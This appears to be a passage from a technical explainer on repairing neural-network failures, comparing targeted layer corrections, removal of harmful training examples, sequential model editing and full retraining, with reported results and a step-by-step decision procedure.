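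They tested this on images that join a photograph to a handwritten digit. The photograph determines the label, but the digit usually agrees with it in training. To measure how much the network relied on each half, they swapped the halves one at a time and compared the changes in the output. The photograph accounted for the following share of the total change:

| Network | Share due to the photograph |
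|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% |
| New last layer | 81.6% |
| New last layer and retrained final convolution | 85.7% |
| New last layer, with attention instead of average pooling | 95.2% |
| Trained from the start on data without the correlation | 95.6% |

Retraining on clean data and replacing the pooling step each nearly removed the dependence on the digit, but retraining the last two layers didn't. Ranking layers by gradient couldn't have identified the pooling step, because that step has no weights.

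### Finding and erasing harmful training examples

Many failures come from wrong labels, outliers or a biased choice of training examples, as Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, point out. Retraining on cleaned data would remove the cause, but someone first has to find the harmful examples. Their method finds them from the failures:

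1. Fine-tune a copy of the network on some of the failures, with a penalty for changing weights that matter to the training data. This penalty comes from elastic weight consolidation, a method for teaching a network new tasks without losing old ones.
2. For every training example z, compute r(z) = log p(z) − log p*(z), where p is the probability that the original network gives the example's label, and p* is the probability after fine-tuning.
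3. Treat the examples with the highest positive scores as the likely causes.
4. Erase their influence. The engineer can fine-tune on the remaining data, or raise the loss on the harmful examples under the same penalty as before.

Suppose the network misreads some images of 7 as 1, and fine-tuning teaches it to correct them. For a training image of a 7 mislabelled "1", the probability of the given label might fall from 0.9 to 0.3, which gives a score of 1.1. For a correctly labelled 7, it might rise from 0.6 to 0.8, which gives a score of −0.29. The first label conflicts with the correction, while the second agrees with it. The method adjusts weights throughout the network, so it works without identifying the responsible layer.

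Tanno and colleagues split the failures in half and used only one half to find the causes. Accuracy on the held-out half measures how well the repair generalises. Accuracy on images the network already got right measures the repair's specificity, meaning how little it disturbs correct predictions.

The method was tested on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 after some labels were swapped between similar classes, such as cats and dogs. Removing the highest-scoring training examples and then fine-tuning fixed more held-out failures than removing random examples, without reducing accuracy on images the network already classified correctly. On MNIST, removing about 1,000 of the 3,000 training images worked better than removing only the mislabeled ones.

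When some of the training images had random noise added instead, the method selected few of them, yet removing the examples it did select fixed more failures than removing all the noisy images. The most visible defect in a dataset may not be what causes the errors, so an engineer who cleans up only that defect could retrain the whole network and see little improvement.

The evidence for erasing examples directly, without fine-tuning on the remaining data, is less complete because the comparison on CIFAR-10 doesn't include full retraining. The penalty-based method fixed up to 5 percentage points more failures than an older deletion method, but its best accuracy on the other images was slightly lower. Tanno and colleagues argue against retraining because the new network could differ greatly from the original and lose properties that its users want to keep.

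### Repairing one kind of failure at a time

A failure set may contain several kinds of error that need different changes. In *A Principled Approach to Failure Analysis and Model Repairment*, Henn, Sakamoto and colleagues (2021) use gradients to sort errors rather than layers. They compute the gradient of the loss for each failure, compress it to ten numbers and group failures with similar results.

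One way to judge a grouping of a network's failures is to fine-tune the network on one group at a time. A group is learnable if the network then gets held-out failures from that group right, and independent if the repair does much less for the other groups. Independence is measured as accuracy on the repaired group minus average accuracy on the others, so accuracies of 92% and 23% give 0.69. On images of bowel tissue, grouping by gradient matched grouping by tissue type on learnability (0.92 for both) and beat it on independence (0.69 against 0.58). The test somewhat favours grouping by gradient, because fine-tuning also uses gradients.

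Henn and colleagues then compared several ways of repairing a tissue classifier and a detector that finds catheters in ultrasound images. In the table, "fixed" is the share of held-out failures that the repair corrected, averaged over the kinds of failure. In rows where kinds of failure were repaired one at a time, it covers only the kind being repaired. "Kept" is the share of previously correct test cases that stayed correct.

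| Fine-tuning data | Tissue: fixed | Tissue: kept | Tissue: accuracy | Catheter: fixed | Catheter: kept | Catheter: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0% | 100% | 91% | 0% | 100% | 59% |
| One kind of failure | 96% | 81% | 77% | 82% | 32% | 36% |
| One kind, plus correct cases | 92% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 73% | 64% |
| All failures | 74% | 19% | 24% | 63% | 64% | 66% |
| All failures, plus correct cases | 62% | 90% | 88% | 61% | 86% | 78% |

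Fine-tuning the tissue classifier only on its failures severely reduced its accuracy. Adding cases it had classified correctly prevented most of that loss, but every repair still left it less accurate than before. In contrast, the best repair of the catheter detector raised its accuracy by 19 points.

The difference follows mostly from how accurate the two models were at the start. If a model gets a share e of its inputs wrong, and a repair fixes a share f of those and breaks a share b of the rest, accuracy improves only when

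e × f > (1 − e) × b

The tissue classifier was wrong on 9% of cases, so breaking 1% of the correct cases would cancel out fixing about 10% of the failures. The catheter detector was wrong on 41%, so breaking 1% would cancel out fixing only about 1.4%. For a ResNet-18 with 95.5% accuracy, the figure is about 21%. A correction to an accurate network must therefore break very few correct cases to improve it overall. Reporting only the share of failures fixed can make a harmful correction look good.

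### Many corrections in a row

A deployed model may need corrections every week, and each one could undo the last. Language models have done badly when edited repeatedly. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) first tested single edits, using factual questions that the models had answered wrongly. On average across six editing methods, Llama-2-7b answered correctly after 38.5% of the edits, compared with about 96% in the usual tests.

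The usual tests of edited models supply the correct preceding tokens as the model generates each new one, so an early mistake can't affect later words. They also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. When the answer was "April 1st", one edited model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", which counts as correct if the test stops after two words.

Editing methods did far worse when they applied 1,000 edits one after another to the same model. ROME, a rank-one method that worked well for single facts, ended with about 0.1% of its edits still working. The methods other than fine-tuning averaged about 3%. Simple fine-tuning kept 40.5%, but it badly disrupted the models' answers to unrelated questions. MEMIT can make many edits at once, but later batches undid much of the first.

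*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, attributes much of fine-tuning's poor record to the order of training. Editing studies had usually trained on one fact until the model learned it, then moved to the next without returning to earlier ones. Ordinary training goes through the whole list in every epoch. Switching to this order, with nothing else changed, raised the success rate for 1,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B from 75.3% to 99.7%. Also training on several facts per step reduced the damage to the model's other abilities.

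The paper also tested fine-tuning LLaMA-3-8B in 160 different places, using five choices of weights in each of its 32 layers. Nearly all of them let the model answer the edited questions almost perfectly. Fine-tuning early layers worked better for rephrased questions, while fine-tuning later layers better preserved the model's general abilities. Fine-tuning several layers or the whole model worked so badly that the paper leaves these results out of the comparison. This is one of the few cases where changing fewer weights clearly helped, although the paper doesn't give figures.

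The table shows the results of 3,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B on factual questions. The fine-tuning updated one set of MLP weights in layer 22. General ability is the average score on five benchmarks.

| Method | Edited questions right | Rephrased questions right | General ability | Seconds per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | – | – | 57.3% | – |
| MEMIT | 26.2% | 23.3% | 25.7% | 9.90 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 40.6% | 54.7% | 12.31 |
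| RLEdit | 66.7% | 59.4% | 57.4% | 0.58 |
| Localised fine-tuning | 99.0% | 75.8% | 57.0% | 0.27 |

The method also worked at a much larger scale. After 100,000 edits to Qwen2.5-72B, the model answered 99.8% of the edited questions correctly, and its general ability score had fallen only from 64.8% to 62.5%. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, a 2024 paper, had already reported that fine-tuning could match or beat specialised editing methods when many facts needed changing.

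Part of the advantage comes from training on all 3,000 facts again in every epoch, which an editor working through a stream of requests can't do. But an engineer can keep a list of past corrections and fine-tune on the whole list whenever a new one arrives, as *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* suggests. The remaining weakness is generalisation. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B answered 99.7% of the edited questions correctly, but only 11.8% when irrelevant text came before the question.

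### When no local change is enough

A correction can use only the information that reaches the layer it changes. If two images produce identical activations at layer 5, no change to layers 6 and above can give them different labels. The same problem arose in the two-layer network when w₁ was 0.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network to tell cars from trucks in images that also contained a digit, which matched the label in every training image. When tested on images where the digit and label disagreed, the network misclassified every image in the worst group, and training a new last layer did not let it tell cars from trucks with high accuracy. A new last layer did achieve this when the digit had matched the label in 99% of the training images instead of all of them.

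Changing earlier layers might restore the missing information, but the network has to learn a new feature, which takes many varied examples. A few dozen failures are unlikely to be enough. In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues tried to make an ImageNet classifier rely more on shape and less on texture. When the two conflicted, the original network classified images by shape 21.4% of the time. Training a new last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network from the start on those images raised it to 81.4%. However, the fully retrained network was the least accurate on ordinary photographs, at 60.3%, compared with 65.1% for the network with the new last layer and 76.0% for the original.

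A network can also be too small for its task. In that case, fixing some errors tends to cause others, and retraining the same network on the same data won't help much either. If a larger network trained on the same data avoids the errors, capacity is the likely problem.

### What each option changes

Full retraining can remove a cause of errors that lies in the data, and it lets every layer adapt. It gave higher accuracy than NeuRecover's targeted repairs in all nine of Tokui and colleagues' comparisons. But a new network makes different mistakes from the old one even when the data stays the same. One of the networks Pasichnyk trained from scratch, with a different momentum schedule, got at least 138 images wrong that the original got right, whereas retraining three layer groups caused 49 new errors. If a hospital has spent months checking how a model behaves, checking a replacement may cost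 far more than the computing time to train it.

A targeted correction keeps most of the model's behaviour and can work with very little data. In one case, a single clean image was enough to remove most of a backdoor. Correction may also be the only option if the original training data is no longer available. Its main risk is hiding the cause of the errors. Wrong labels that stay in the training set will produce the same errors the next time someone trains on it.

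### A decision procedure

1. **Look for the cause.** Sort the failures into kinds and check the labels of similar training examples. Then train a new last layer on stored features from a balanced set of examples. If it gets held-out failures right, the network already has the features it needs.

2. **Split the data before correcting anything.** One part is for diagnosis and training, and should include inputs that the network gets right. A second part is for choosing between layers and settings. A third, for the final test, should contain held-out failures and correct inputs in the proportions that the model meets in use. Past corrections need a test set of their own. With 100 held-out failures, the measured share fixed is uncertain by up to about 10 percentage points either way. If 1,000 correct inputs show no new errors, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

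3. **Run the controls.** Use the same data to train all the layers for equal compute, several random sets of layers with about as many weights, and the last layer alone. With the savings worked out for Pasichnyk's three groups, 30 epochs of targeted correction cost as much as about 25 epochs of training everything. Each option needs its own learning rate, since a setting that suits one layer can damage the model through another. If the budget allows, include one full retraining on corrected data.

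4. **Compare net errors fixed on the final test.** Count errors fixed and new errors separately, and give more weight to the dangerous ones. Use McNemar's test and repeated runs to check whether the differences could be due to chance. Any change to a network will fix some failures, so the share fixed means little without the same figure for the random layers.

5. **Choose according to the results.**

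| Result | Choice |
|---|---|
| The selected layers beat every control on held-out failures and cause few new errors | Use the targeted correction |
| The last layer alone does as well | Retrain the last layer, which costs least |
| Training all the layers does as well or better for equal compute | Fine-tune the whole network |
| Random layers do as well as the selected ones | Ignore the ranking and use the best-performing control |
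| The correction fixes the failures used for training but not the held-out ones | Collect more examples of the failure and retrain |
| Every correction causes more errors than it fixes | Keep the original network, or retrain if the failures are serious |
| Earlier corrections stop working | Fine-tune on the full list of corrections, and retrain if that also fails |
| The errors come from widespread faults in the training data | Correct the data and retrain |
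| Neither a new last layer nor fine-tuning all the layers can fix held-out failures | Retrain on broader data, or use a larger network |

An engineer can also do both in turn. A correction that passes the final test can stop a serious error within hours, and a network retrained on better data can replace the corrected one after passing the same test.
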